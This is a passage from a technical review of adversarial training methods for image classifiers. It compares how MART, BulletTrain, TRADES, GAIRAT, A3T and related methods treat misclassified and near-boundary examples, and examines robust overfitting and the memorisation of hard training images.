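| Correctly classified, attacked | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 2.00 |
| Misclassified, attacked | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 3.91 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 4.46 |
| Misclassified, left clean | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2.12 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 2.12 |

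The attack changes the predictions more for the correctly classified example, but the misclassified example gets a larger penalty because of its weight. If training leaves the misclassified image unperturbed, its penalty disappears.

Wang and colleagues tested ResNet-18 with parts of the loss removed or replaced. Robustness fell when they removed the KL term, the weight or both. The weight helped throughout training, while the KL term mainly limited overfitting after about epoch 80. Robustness also fell substantially when they replaced BCE with ordinary cross-entropy, or computed BCE on clean images instead of attacked ones. The clean-image version overfitted badly late in training, but it used clean images in the BCE term for every example, so it doesn't isolate the effect of leaving misclassified examples unperturbed.

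Part of MART's advantage over standard PGD training comes from its boosted loss, which applies to all examples, rather than from its treatment of misclassified ones. On a large network, WideResNet-34-10, Wang and colleagues report 57.39% robust accuracy under PGD-20 at the last epoch, compared with 49.31% for standard PGD training. Altinisik and colleagues ran MART with ordinary cross-entropy in place of the boosted loss and got 52.22%. Going by these figures, the boosted loss accounts for about five of the eight points gained at the last epoch, and a little over two of the six gained at the best epoch.

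MART's advantage shrinks further under stronger attacks. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times with each method. MART led standard training by 53.61% to 51.81% under ten-step PGD, but the two nearly tied under AutoAttack, at 46.70% and 46.74%. They also nearly tied under AutoAttack with a larger network, at 50.89% and 50.96%. When the larger network was trained on harder datasets, MART kept a lead under AutoAttack of 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. A gain of a point or two for MART under PGD on CIFAR-10 is therefore not strong evidence of greater robustness.

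### BulletTrain applied to MART

MART gives its heaviest consistency penalty to the examples that BulletTrain would leave clean. Hua and colleagues combined the two methods on CIFAR-10, which is a more direct test than comparing their MNIST result with the fixed-set experiment. If an example gets no attack steps, x̂ equals x. The KL term is then zero whatever the network's weights, so it adds nothing to the update, and only BCE on the clean image remains. On average, this happened to about a quarter of the training examples.

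Hua and colleagues used WideResNet-34-10 and tested it with PGD-20. They also applied their method to TRADES.

| Training method | Steps on misclassified | Steps on boundary | Steps on robust | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 10 | 10 | 10 | 84.17% | 57.39% |
| MART + BulletTrain | 0 | 10 | 1 | 87.12% | 58.11% |
| MART + BulletTrain | 0 | 10 | 2 | 86.60% | 58.74% |
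| TRADES | 10 | 10 | 10 | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| TRADES + BulletTrain | 0 | 10 | 0 | 87.50% | 52.10% |
| TRADES + BulletTrain | 0 | 10 | 2 | 85.89% | 56.35% |

MART gained 1.35 points of robust accuracy and 2.43 points of clean accuracy with two attack steps on robust examples. BulletTrain did not cause the sharp fall in robustness that Wang and colleagues saw, although it left twice as large a share of the data unperturbed at any one time.

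BulletTrain's gain in robust accuracy, from 57.39% to 58.74%, may be smaller than it looks. The 57.39% baseline is identical to the figure Wang and colleagues report for MART at the last epoch. Their best epoch reached 58.56%, only 0.18 points below BulletTrain. If BulletTrain's figure also comes from its best epoch, the two methods are practically tied. A tie would still support BulletTrain, which only has to avoid losing robust accuracy.

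BulletTrain left misclassified examples clean, but it also cut the attack on robust examples from ten steps to one or two. In principle, a benefit from the weaker attacks could have hidden a loss from leaving misclassified examples clean.

The other runs make that less likely. Every MART and TRADES run with BulletTrain left misclassified examples clean, so differences between those runs show the effect of using more attack steps on robust examples. Going from one step to two raised MART's robust accuracy by 0.63 points, and going from none to two raised TRADES's by 4.25 points. On MNIST, the network also did worse without attacks on robust examples. If more steps on robust examples generally help, cutting them from ten to two should have lowered robustness slightly, not raised it.

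This argument extends a trend seen at zero, one and two steps to ten steps, where it might not hold. Robust accuracy under MART fell by more than a point between its best and last epochs, and a weaker attack might reduce that kind of overfitting. A cleaner test would keep ten steps for boundary and robust examples and change only the number for misclassified ones, but in Hua and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, BulletTrain never gave robust examples more than five steps.

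Hua and colleagues checked the TRADES result, but not the MART result, with stronger attacks. Under PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts, TRADES scored 54.33% and the version with BulletTrain scored 54.32%. With 1,000 steps and five restarts, the scores were 54.49% and 54.41%. The consistency term in TRADES is zero on a clean image, so the roughly 18% of examples left unperturbed contributed only an ordinary classification loss. Any loss of robustness from leaving them clean and using a weaker attack on robust examples was too small to see in these tests.

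MART's sliding weight may partly explain why it can lose its penalty on misclassified examples without losing robustness, though nobody has tested this here. An image that the network classifies correctly, but with a probability of only 0.4, still has a weight of 0.6. If an attack can change the network's prediction for that image, the image is a boundary example, and BulletTrain attacks it with all ten steps. MART therefore keeps a strong consistency penalty on many uncertain examples even after BulletTrain removes the penalty from misclassified ones.

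### Fixed sets and changing groups

The two papers most likely disagree because they identify misclassified examples at different times. Wang and colleagues chose their 6,500 images once, using a network that had already finished training. They then left those images unperturbed throughout a new training run, regardless of whether the new network classified them correctly. Hua and colleagues checked which examples were misclassified in every batch.

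In the four-point example, the point (0.3, 0.4) was misclassified at first and became a boundary example after a few updates. BulletTrain would start applying full attacks to it as soon as it changed group. If the set of unperturbed examples were fixed, the point would stay clean for the rest of training, even though an attack could now change its predicted class.

Many of the 6,500 images probably went through the same change. Clean images are easier to learn than attacked ones, so the new network could have learned to classify much of the set correctly. Those images would then have been boundary or robust examples that were never attacked. Since they were still difficult for the first network after full training, they would probably have had thin margins and belonged to the boundary group, where Hua and colleagues found attacks essential on MNIST.

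On this reading, robustness falls drastically because training never attacks a set of difficult images, so the fall is not evidence that attacking those images helps while they are misclassified. This explanation is an inference that depends on how many of the images the new network came to classify correctly, which the published curves do not show. An easy test would be to attack each image in the set only while the current network classifies it correctly.

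This may also change how to interpret the comparison between one step and none. If many of the images became boundary or robust examples, a one-step attack would have given them some protection when they needed it. In the TRADES runs, perturbing robust examples with just two steps gained the network 4.25 points. The success of the one-step attack on the fixed set therefore doesn't prove that currently misclassified examples need even one step.

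Wang and colleagues' paper contains another hint that leaving misclassified examples clean has a different effect when the group changes during training. They tested MMA training, which leaves clean any example the current network misclassifies. It scored 48.33% on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, compared with 47.55% for standard training. But MMA also changes the attacks on correctly classified examples, and it does less well under AutoAttack, where Altinisik and colleagues list 41.44% for MMA and 44.04% for standard training, although the MMA network was smaller.

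### Later tests

Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, studied another fixed set of difficult images and found a much milder effect. They trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. For each image, they kept a running average of the probability the network assigned to the correct class under attack. Just before epoch 50, they selected the 30% of training images with the lowest averages. For the rest of training, they reduced the weight of the consistency term on those images from 6 to 4.

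In Ge and colleagues' experiment, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell only a little. The trade-off was worse when they reduced the same weight on the 30% of images with the highest averages. Since the set was fixed here too, using a fixed set does not by itself make robustness fall sharply. But they still attacked every image, kept two-thirds of the original weight and made the change only after 49 epochs of normal training. Their result fits the idea that difficult images need some robust training but not the full amount.

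A related method, from Zhang, Xu and colleagues' *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), checks the network's prediction before each PGD step. In the strictest version, the attack stops at the first wrong prediction, so an image that starts out misclassified gets no steps. A setting called τ allows a few extra steps. With τ = 1, an image that starts out misclassified gets one step, provided the network still gets it wrong afterwards. The method therefore covers both the "no attack" and "weak attack" treatments, and it updates which images count as misclassified as the network changes.

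The method's reported clean accuracy is better than that of standard adversarial training, and its reported robust accuracy is competitive. Leaving misclassified examples clean may contribute to these results, but the method also stops the attack early on boundary examples, so the results can't be credited to either change alone.

The closest test of the BulletTrain rule on CIFAR-10 goes against it. In *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 with a one-step attack and a budget of 8/255. They compared attacking every example, only the correctly classified ones, and only the misclassified ones, keeping the remaining examples in training as clean images. Nothing else differed, so no version separately reduced the attack on robust examples.

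Attacking every training example gave higher robust accuracy than leaving the misclassified ones clean. Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, an extended version of the same work, that attacked versions of misclassified examples "still play important roles". Both papers describe the same experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence. They group examples by the current network's predictions, so a set chosen in advance cannot explain the lower robust accuracy.

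The result is harder to interpret because one-step training was unstable, so comparisons between runs can depend on the epoch. Attacking every example gave higher robust accuracy but a less steady run, and attacking only the misclassified examples made accuracy swing sharply. In a similar run that attacked every example, training collapsed at epoch 91. From then on, the one-step attack moved most misclassified images into their correct class, making them easier to classify when it should have made them harder.

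One-step training may also rely more on misclassified examples than PGD training does. A one-step attack misses some of the perturbations that would make the network misclassify a boundary example, so the network learns less from these examples and may need the other groups to make up for it. When PGD takes ten steps on each boundary example, the other groups' extra contribution could be negligible. Tong and colleagues did not run the comparison with PGD, so it is also possible that leaving misclassified examples clean always reduces robustness slightly on CIFAR-10, and that the other changes in the BulletTrain runs compensated for it.

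## How close to the decision boundary are the examples that benefit?

BulletTrain's rule also directs attack effort to boundary examples. On MNIST, robustness collapsed when those examples were not attacked. But Wang, Ye and colleagues found in *Robust Alignment* that attack strength makes almost no difference to robustness for examples very close to the decision boundary. The two results can both be right because the papers use "boundary" for very different distances.

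### Weakening the attack near the boundary

Wang, Ye and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, using PGD with the usual budget of 8/255. Every run, including the baseline, used the clean versions of misclassified examples. They split the correctly classified examples using a weak attack limited to 0.8/255, a tenth of the budget. They called an example a boundary sample if the weak attack changed the network's prediction, and a non-boundary sample otherwise.

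In the baseline run, both groups faced the full attack. The other runs kept the full attack for one group and cut the perturbation for the other to either 0.8/255 or zero. Neither cut had much effect on robustness when applied to boundary samples, though a perturbation of suitable size improved clean accuracy. The same cuts to non-boundary samples greatly reduced robustness. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no exact figures, so the cuts to boundary samples could still have caused a small loss of robustness.

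The damage from cutting the perturbation of non-boundary samples to zero is unsurprising. Only images within 0.8/255 of the boundary are still perturbed, so the network gets something close to ordinary training. The non-boundary group also includes both examples that a full attack can flip and examples that it cannot, so this experiment alone does not show which of them need the attack.

Wang, Ye and colleagues suggest that fully perturbed versions of images near the boundary contain few patterns that carry over to new images. The network then learns a more complicated boundary to fit them, which lowers clean accuracy without making the network more robust on unseen images.

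### Two definitions of the boundary group

In the four-point example, the point (0.55, 0.55) is a boundary example under BulletTrain's definition. It would be a non-boundary sample in *Robust Alignment*, because an attack with a tenth of the budget lowers its score only from 0.5 to 0.4. A point at (0.505, 0.505), with a score of 0.05 and a margin of 0.005, would be a boundary example under both definitions.

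| Signed margin | Range on CIFAR-10 | Group in BulletTrain | Group in *Robust Alignment* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | below 0 | misclassified | misclassified |
| 0 to ε/10 | 0 to 0.8/255 | boundary | boundary |
| ε/10 to ε | 0.8/255 to 8/255 | boundary | non-boundary |
| Above ε | above 8/255 | robust | non-boundary |

The *Robust Alignment* experiment provides no evidence about misclassified examples, which have margins below zero, because it never varied how it treated them. The BulletTrain runs left these examples clean, with no visible loss of robustness.

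The *Robust Alignment* result suggests that the full attack is unnecessary for examples with margins between 0 and ε/10. BulletTrain didn't separate these examples from the rest of its boundary group, so its MNIST result doesn't show that they need to be attacked.

Examples with margins between ε/10 and ε probably account for most of the benefit. Both papers found serious damage when these examples went unattacked, but each also skipped the attack on a neighbouring band. BulletTrain skipped it on examples closer to the boundary, where *Robust Alignment* found that skipping it hardly mattered. *Robust Alignment* skipped it on examples with margins above ε. The BulletTrain runs suggest that attacking those robust examples has some value, but on MNIST it mattered much less than attacking the whole boundary group.

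This reasoning combines results from different datasets and networks. A direct test would remove the attack only from examples with margins between ε/10 and ε, but neither paper includes this test.

### How many examples are within ε/10?

The examples closest to the boundary may matter little because there are few of them. Measurements by Liang and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 with standard PGD on CIFAR-10, allow a rough estimate. They estimated the margins of the correctly classified training images with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and moves the image towards it until the predicted class changes. The closest 40% of these images had margins of up to about 5/255, the next 30% averaged about 10/255, and the farthest 30% started at about 15/255.

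If the margins in the closest group are evenly spread, about 6% of the correctly classified images lie within 0.8/255 of the boundary and, by a similar calculation, about half lie within 8/255. By these estimates, *Robust Alignment* would have weakened the attack on only about an eighth of the examples in BulletTrain's boundary group. The true share could be quite different, because the margins may not be evenly spread and DeepFool can overestimate them.

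Nothing in the linear model suggests that these examples matter less individually. A full attack raises the pull of the point (0.505, 0.505) from 0.49 to 0.72, which is 95% of the increase for (0.55, 0.55), a point in the middle of BulletTrain's boundary group. A useful control would weaken the attack on an equal number of examples with margins between ε/10 and ε. If robustness again barely changed, the group's small size would be enough to explain the result.

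Examples may also spend little time this close to the boundary. If an update moves (0.505, 0.505) to a margin of 0.02, the weak attack no longer flips it, and a method that keeps rechecking examples would start attacking it at full strength. Such a method delays the full attack on an example until its margin is large enough to withstand the weak one.

Liang and colleagues used their measurements to design moderate-margin adversarial training, or MMAT. It gives the closest group a budget of 5/255, the middle group 10/255 and the farthest group 15/255, and it leaves misclassified examples clean. Measuring every margin during training would be slow, so MMAT can sort images by the network's highest class score instead. Images with scores up to 2 go in the closest group, and those with scores above 6 go in the farthest.

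They varied both the budget for the closest group and the score that defines it:

| Highest score allowed in closest group | Budget for that group | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/255 | 85.15% | 55.16% |
| 2 | 5/255 | 85.32% | 55.58% |
| 2 | 7/255 | 84.77% | 55.69% |
| 3 | 5/255 | 86.36% | 53.77% |
| 4 | 5/255 | 87.71% | 52.13% |

More than doubling the budget for the group closest to the boundary raised robust accuracy by only about half a point. Widening the group, so that more images received 5/255 instead of 10/255, lowered robust accuracy by up to 3.45 points. This fits the *Robust Alignment* result that a weaker attack does little harm when only the examples nearest the boundary receive it, but does more harm as more examples are included.

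Liang and colleagues also tried including misclassified images in the three groups, so that these were attacked too. Both clean and robust accuracy fell. This supports leaving misclassified images clean, and the experiment used a ten-step attack, unlike the one by Tong and colleagues. But an image's highest score can belong to a wrong class, so a confidently misclassified image could have received a budget of 15/255. The result therefore doesn't show that attacking misclassified images at the usual 8/255 lowers accuracy.

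### The training method in *Robust Alignment*

Wang, Ye and colleagues turned their finding into a method called robust alignment adversarial training, or RAAT. It runs the weak attack on every example and uses the result to choose which version to train on:

$$
\ell(x) = \begin{cases}
\mathrm{CE}(p(\hat{x}_{\varepsilon}), y) & \text{if the network classifies } \hat{x}_{\varepsilon/10} \text{ correctly} \\
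\mathrm{CE}(p(\hat{x}_{\varepsilon/10}), y) & \text{if it does not}
\end{cases}
$$

CE is cross-entropy, and the subscript on x̂ gives the attack's budget. The network usually still gets a misclassified example wrong after the weak attack, so RAAT trains on a slightly perturbed version of it, whereas the initial experiment used the clean version. The variant RAAT++ adds MART's consistency penalty, which uses the full attack and gives misclassified examples the most weight. The success of these methods is therefore not evidence for leaving misclassified examples clean.

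RAAT also adds a penalty for correctly classified examples. It makes two versions of an image by random cropping and flipping, attacks both with the full budget, and blends the attacked versions. The penalty trains the network to make its prediction for the blend match the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions. Because the penalty also applies to boundary samples, they still receive the full attack. RAAT is designed to improve accuracy, and its extra attacks slow training.

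On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT averaged 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for standard PGD training. Wang, Ye and colleagues tested the weaker perturbation and the blending penalty separately, and each improved both clean and robust accuracy. RAAT's gain in robust accuracy over other strong methods is small. TRADES reached 47.62% under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was only 79.67%.

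### More weight or less perturbation?

Researchers disagreed about how to treat examples near the decision boundary long before *Robust Alignment*. Some methods give these examples more weight in the loss, while others limit how far training pushes the boundary away from them. *TART* (Yi, Lai and Li, 2024) treats changing the weights and changing the perturbation budgets as separate lines of work. In principle, a method could do both by giving an example more weight and a smaller perturbation.

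GAIRAT, short for geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, gives these examples more weight. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked image, so training should concentrate on those that do most to shape the boundary. They measure closeness by κ, the number of PGD steps that an image withstands before the network gets it wrong. Its weight is

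$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

where K is the total number of steps and λ shifts the whole curve. With K = 10 and λ = 0, an image that withstands three steps has a weight of 0.98, one that withstands five has 0.5, and one that withstands seven has 0.02. GAIRAT then rescales the weights within each batch. It starts using them only after an initial period of normal training, because distances to the boundary mean little while the network is still poor.

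A misclassified image needs no attack steps to fool the model, so it gets the largest weight. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues mention that training could discard misclassified images far from the boundary as outliers, but they did not do this. GAIRAT thus prioritizes boundary examples, as BulletTrain does, but takes the opposite approach to misclassified ones.

Step counts are a crude measure of distance. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* that these counts take only a few values and depend on the path of the attack. One of their images withstood all 50 steps of ordinary PGD, so GAIRAT would have treated it as safe, but a version of PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size fooled the network at step 15.

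Their alternative, MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), uses the gap between two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PM} = p_y - \max_{j \neq y} p_j, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\gamma(\mathrm{PM} - \beta)\big)}$$

PM works like the logit margin but uses probabilities instead of raw scores, so it is also zero at the boundary. Wang, Liu and colleagues usually calculate it on the attacked image. The constant γ sets how sharply the weight changes with PM, and β sets the PM value at which the weight is one half.

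The version of MAIL based on standard adversarial training uses γ = 10 and β = −0.5. An attacked image exactly on the boundary then has a weight of only 0.007 before rescaling, while one with a gap of −0.8 has a weight of 0.95. These settings give the most weight to attacked images that the network gets badly wrong. Some of these come from clean images near the boundary, but others come from images that the network misclassified before the attack. MAIL's results therefore provide little evidence about the value of examples near the boundary alone.

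On the other side of the dispute, Ding and colleagues' MMA training sets each perturbation's size to the example's own margin, and MMAT uses its three fixed budgets. Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) is less direct. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* that adversarial training widens margins too much in some directions, which lowers clean accuracy.

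HAT keeps the usual attacked image, x + δ, and adds a helper image twice as far out, at x + 2δ. According to *HALO* (2025), the helper image's label is whatever class an ordinary, non-robust network predicts at x + δ. If that class differs from the original, HAT trains the robust network to predict the original class at x + δ and the other class at x + 2δ, so the boundary has to pass between the two images. This limits how far the boundary moves, but it doesn't weaken the attack on examples near the boundary.

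### Results under stronger attacks

GAIRAT's first results looked strong. With a large network on CIFAR-10, it reached 57.81% accuracy under PGD-20 at its best epoch, compared with 51.96% for standard adversarial training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that it did not perform equally well against all attacks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) removed the advantage with a simple attack. They multiplied the network's class scores by ten before calculating the attack's loss, which leaves the predicted class unchanged but alters the gradient that the attack follows. The scaling lowered GAIRAT's last-epoch accuracy under PGD-20 from 53.76% to 43.89%. It also made the attack less effective against standard training, so the fairest comparison uses each network's lowest accuracy under any of the attacks.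 The lowest accuracy was 43.27% for GAIRAT and 46.08% for standard training, both under a longer attack with several restarts.

Tests with AutoAttack confirmed the weakness. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022), Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues retrained several methods three times each. The table compares their AutoAttack results with those from the MAIL and MMAT papers, all on CIFAR-10 with versions of ResNet-18. Training details differ, so comparisons are safest within a column.

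| Training method | Kanai and colleagues | Wang, Liu and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 48.0% | 44.90% | 47.67% |
| TRADES | 48.8% | 48.10% | 48.33% |
| GAIRAT | 37.7% | 33.35% | – |
| MAIL, standard version | 39.6% | 44.22% | – |
| MAIL with TRADES | – | 50.60% | – |
| MMA | 37.2% | – | – |
| HAT | – | – | 47.28% |
| MMAT | – | – | 48.49% |

GAIRAT and MMA treat examples near the boundary in opposite ways, yet both scored more than ten points below standard training in the retest by Kanai and colleagues. MMA did have higher clean accuracy, at 85.5% compared with 81.6%. MAIL's standard version nearly matched standard training in its own paper but scored well below it in the retest. MAIL did better when combined with TRADES, gaining 2.5 points.

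Methods that restrain the boundary more gently performed better. MMAT beat standard training by 0.8 points, but it also used a boosted loss and a second network as a teacher, so the gain may not come from its budgets. HAT lost 0.4 points of robust accuracy and gained about 2.5 points of clean accuracy. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) reports a higher AutoAttack figure for HAT on ResNet-18, 49.08%.

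Kanai and colleagues traced the failures to the logit margins of attacked training images. Under standard training, these margins form two clusters, one near zero and one farther from zero for images that the network classifies easily. GAIRAT, MAIL and MMA produce a single cluster near zero. These methods narrowed the margins of easy images without widening those of difficult ones. For GAIRAT and MAIL, this follows from the weighting, because the average weight stays at one and extra weight on some images means less on the rest.

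They then tested SOVR, a method meant to emphasise difficult images without neglecting the easy ones. It attacks every image at full strength but applies a stronger loss to the 40% of each batch with the smallest logit margins after the attack. The other 60% keep ordinary cross-entropy at full weight. SOVR scored 49.4% under AutoAttack, 1.4 points above standard training. Applying the stronger loss to every image gave a worse result because the network overfitted.

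## Can attacking misclassified examples make a network worse?

Some researchers argue that attacking misclassified examples damages the network, so skipping these attacks would do more than save time. Altinisik and colleagues blame the direction in which the attack moves a misclassified example. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that a network can fit the hardest attacked images only by memorising them, which makes it less robust on new images.

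### Moving the example towards the boundary

According to Altinisik and colleagues, the network misclassifies an example because training examples of another class lie close to it. The attack moves the example further in among them but keeps its original label. The resulting loss is large, so it strongly affects the weight updates, and a big network can fit the attacked example by bending the decision boundary around that one spot. The network then misclassifies new inputs that fall inside the bend.

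Their remedy, accuracy aware adversarial training or A3T, changes one symbol in the attack. Standard PGD looks for the perturbation that most raises the loss for the correct label y. A3T uses the label ŷ that the network currently predicts, and then trains on the result with the correct label as usual:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, \hat{y}), \qquad \min_\theta\; L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

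For a correctly classified example, the two labels are the same, so the attack doesn't change. If the example is misclassified, the attack now pushes it away from the wrong label. In the four-point example, A3T moves the point (0.3, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.5), where its signed margin is −0.05, compared with −0.25 after a standard attack.

Altinisik and colleagues prove for a linear model with logistic loss that A3T's version of a misclassified example is never further from the boundary than the standard attack's version, because A3T moves the example towards the boundary and the standard attack moves it the same distance away. The theorem doesn't rule out A3T's version being further from the boundary than the clean input. For example, a perturbation that raises the score by 1 would move a point from −0.1 to 0.9, on the correct side but nine times as far from the boundary as it began. With ten classes,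 lowering the predicted class's score may also just make the network predict a different wrong class.

The first test of A3T used a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes and only 32 training points. The standard attack placed its altered copies of misclassified points among points of the other class, whereas A3T placed them between the original points and the decision boundary. Over 50 runs with different training points, A3T reached 83.6% clean accuracy, 1.2 percentage points above standard adversarial training.

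On CIFAR-10 they trained WideResNet-34-10 for 100 epochs and measured robust accuracy with PGD-20. Their MART run left out the boosted loss.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% |
| MART with cross-entropy | 84.24% | 56.27% | 52.22% |
| A3T | 88.98% | 54.59% | 52.39% |

A3T beat standard training by a little under two points on both clean accuracy and best robust accuracy. But the baseline may not be a fresh run, because its last-epoch figure of 49.31% is identical to the one Wang and colleagues published with MART. MART's result is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because MART attacks misclassified examples in the supposedly harmful direction, yet was the most robust of the three at its best epoch.

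A3T scored 52.07% under AutoAttack. Altinisik and colleagues compare this with 44.04% for standard training, but that figure comes from Mądry and colleagues' original network. Wang, Ye and colleagues got 50.96% from standard training on their larger network, which suggests that A3T's real gain is closer to one percentage point than to eight.

They also fine-tuned a language model, DeBERTa, on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. The attack altered the numerical representations of the words rather than the text. A3T's average score was 3.6 points higher than standard adversarial training's without an attack and 1.5 points higher with one, but each gain depends heavily on a single task. Without an attack, more than three-quarters of the total gain came from MRPC, a paraphrase test on which standard adversarial training did unusually badly (69.8%, against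 88.9% for A3T). Under attack, A3T scored higher on three tasks and lower on four, and its 10.5-point gain on the inference task MNLI was almost as large as the net gain summed over all seven.

None of these experiments tested leaving misclassified examples clean, so A3T's gains could come from the easier versions it adds, from avoiding harder versions, or from both. Altinisik and colleagues varied how far the perturbation lowered the loss, and they report that generalisation did not improve when the perturbed version had about the same loss as the original. Since a clean copy has exactly the original loss, this hints that the gains come from the easier versions, although the paper gives no figures for the test.

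### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images usually peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. It then falls, even as robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and the simplest defence is to stop training early and use the weights from the best epoch.

A3T reduced overfitting but did not eliminate it. Between the best and last epochs, robust accuracy fell by 2.20 points with A3T, compared with 3.37 with standard training and 4.05 with MART. Altinisik and colleagues acknowledge the remaining overfitting and infer that the treatment of misclassified examples is not its main cause.

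*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to the training labels. A standard label assigns the correct class a probability of one. Some images are so ambiguous that no network can reasonably be that confident about every version within the budget, so their labels are in effect partly wrong. The network eventually memorises these labels anyway, which makes it less robust on new images. Two observations support this explanation. Robust overfitting does not occur when the budget is small, and the same images are hard for networks that start from different random weights.

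Lee and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate at epoch 100. Robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images then started to climb, and at the same time robust accuracy on the test set started to drop sharply. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images stayed flat. The timing fits the memorisation account, but cutting the learning rate affects all of training, so removing the hard images is a better test.

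### Removing the hardest images

Lee and colleagues scored an image's difficulty by counting how often the network misclassified its clean version during the first 90 epochs. They then removed either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and finished training on the rest. They measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong test attack designed to run quickly.

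| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.56 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.49 points. The gain in robust accuracy grew until about 20% of the images were removed, then shrank. The gain also depended on the perturbation budget. Removing the hardest 10% raised robust accuracy by 0.76 points at 8/255 and by 0.68 at 4/255, but lowered it by 0.34 at 2/255.

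*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021), an earlier study, supports the same conclusion and uses random removal as a control. Removing images at random soon reduced robustness. Removing the hardest images first, up to 40% of CIFAR-10, lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one point, and robust overfitting disappeared once about 30% had been removed. Dong, Liu and Shang also found that hard images make a network look more robust under PGD than it is under AutoAttack. Lee and colleagues' results show the same pattern, since removing the hardest 10% lowered accuracy under PGD from 56.44% to 56.18% but raised it under the stronger attack.

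The benefit is larger for networks that train for too long. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the 5,000 hardest images from the start and tested the network after the last epoch rather than at its best one. Robust accuracy rose from 46.07% to 48.81%, a gain of 2.74 points. The gain was only 0.76 points when they removed the same number at epoch 90 and used the best epoch. The schedules differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the damage from hard images is robust overfitting, which early stopping already limits.

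Part of the effect may come from the mix of classes. CIFAR-10's hard images are concentrated in certain classes, so removing them changes how often the network sees each class. Lee and colleagues checked this with TRADES, which scored 54.08% with nothing removed. Removing the hardest 10% overall raised that to 54.64%, but removing the hardest 10% within each class gave only 54.22%. With three other measures of difficulty, removal within each class gained nothing. Class mix can't explain all of the effect, because Dong and colleagues also split CIFAR-10 into harder and easier halves with balanced classes, and the easier half produced almost no robust overfitting.

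### Signs of memorisation

To test for memorisation directly, Lee and colleagues trained one network on all the images and another without the 5,000 hardest, then attacked those 5,000 images. The first network got nearly all of them right, while the second got 0%. When they repeated this with the 5,000 easiest images, the network that had never seen them still classified many correctly.

The way Lee and colleagues chose the hard images guarantees some of this striking contrast. They picked images that a network kept getting wrong even while training on them, so we would expect a network that never saw them to do badly, especially under attack. The result still shows that whatever the first network learned from these images, it could not have learned from the other 45,000.

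They also trained networks on only 10,000 images. With ordinary training, the hardest 10,000 were almost as useful as the easiest, giving 77.60% clean accuracy against 78.46%. With adversarial training at a budget of 8/255, the easiest images gave 61.63% clean accuracy and 39.56% robust accuracy. The hardest gave 19.92% clean accuracy and 8.68% robust accuracy, and that robust accuracy is worse than guessing. At a budget of 2/255, the hardest images still gave 22.54% robust accuracy, so they contain something robust to learn, but networks seem unable to learn it at 8/255.

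Another test replaced the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones. Clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points, but robust accuracy fell only from 46.07% to 45.67%. The correct labels on these images therefore contributed little to robustness, and removing the images gave higher robust accuracy than training on them with either set of labels.

Lee and colleagues back this up with a proof, but its assumptions do much of the work. In their model, a normal example carries a robust feature, meaning one that still indicates the class after an attack. A hard example lacks it and instead carries a "memorization feature" that identifies the example during training and fails under attack at test time. Adversarial training on m normal and n hard examples gives the robust feature a weight of

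$$w_0 = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

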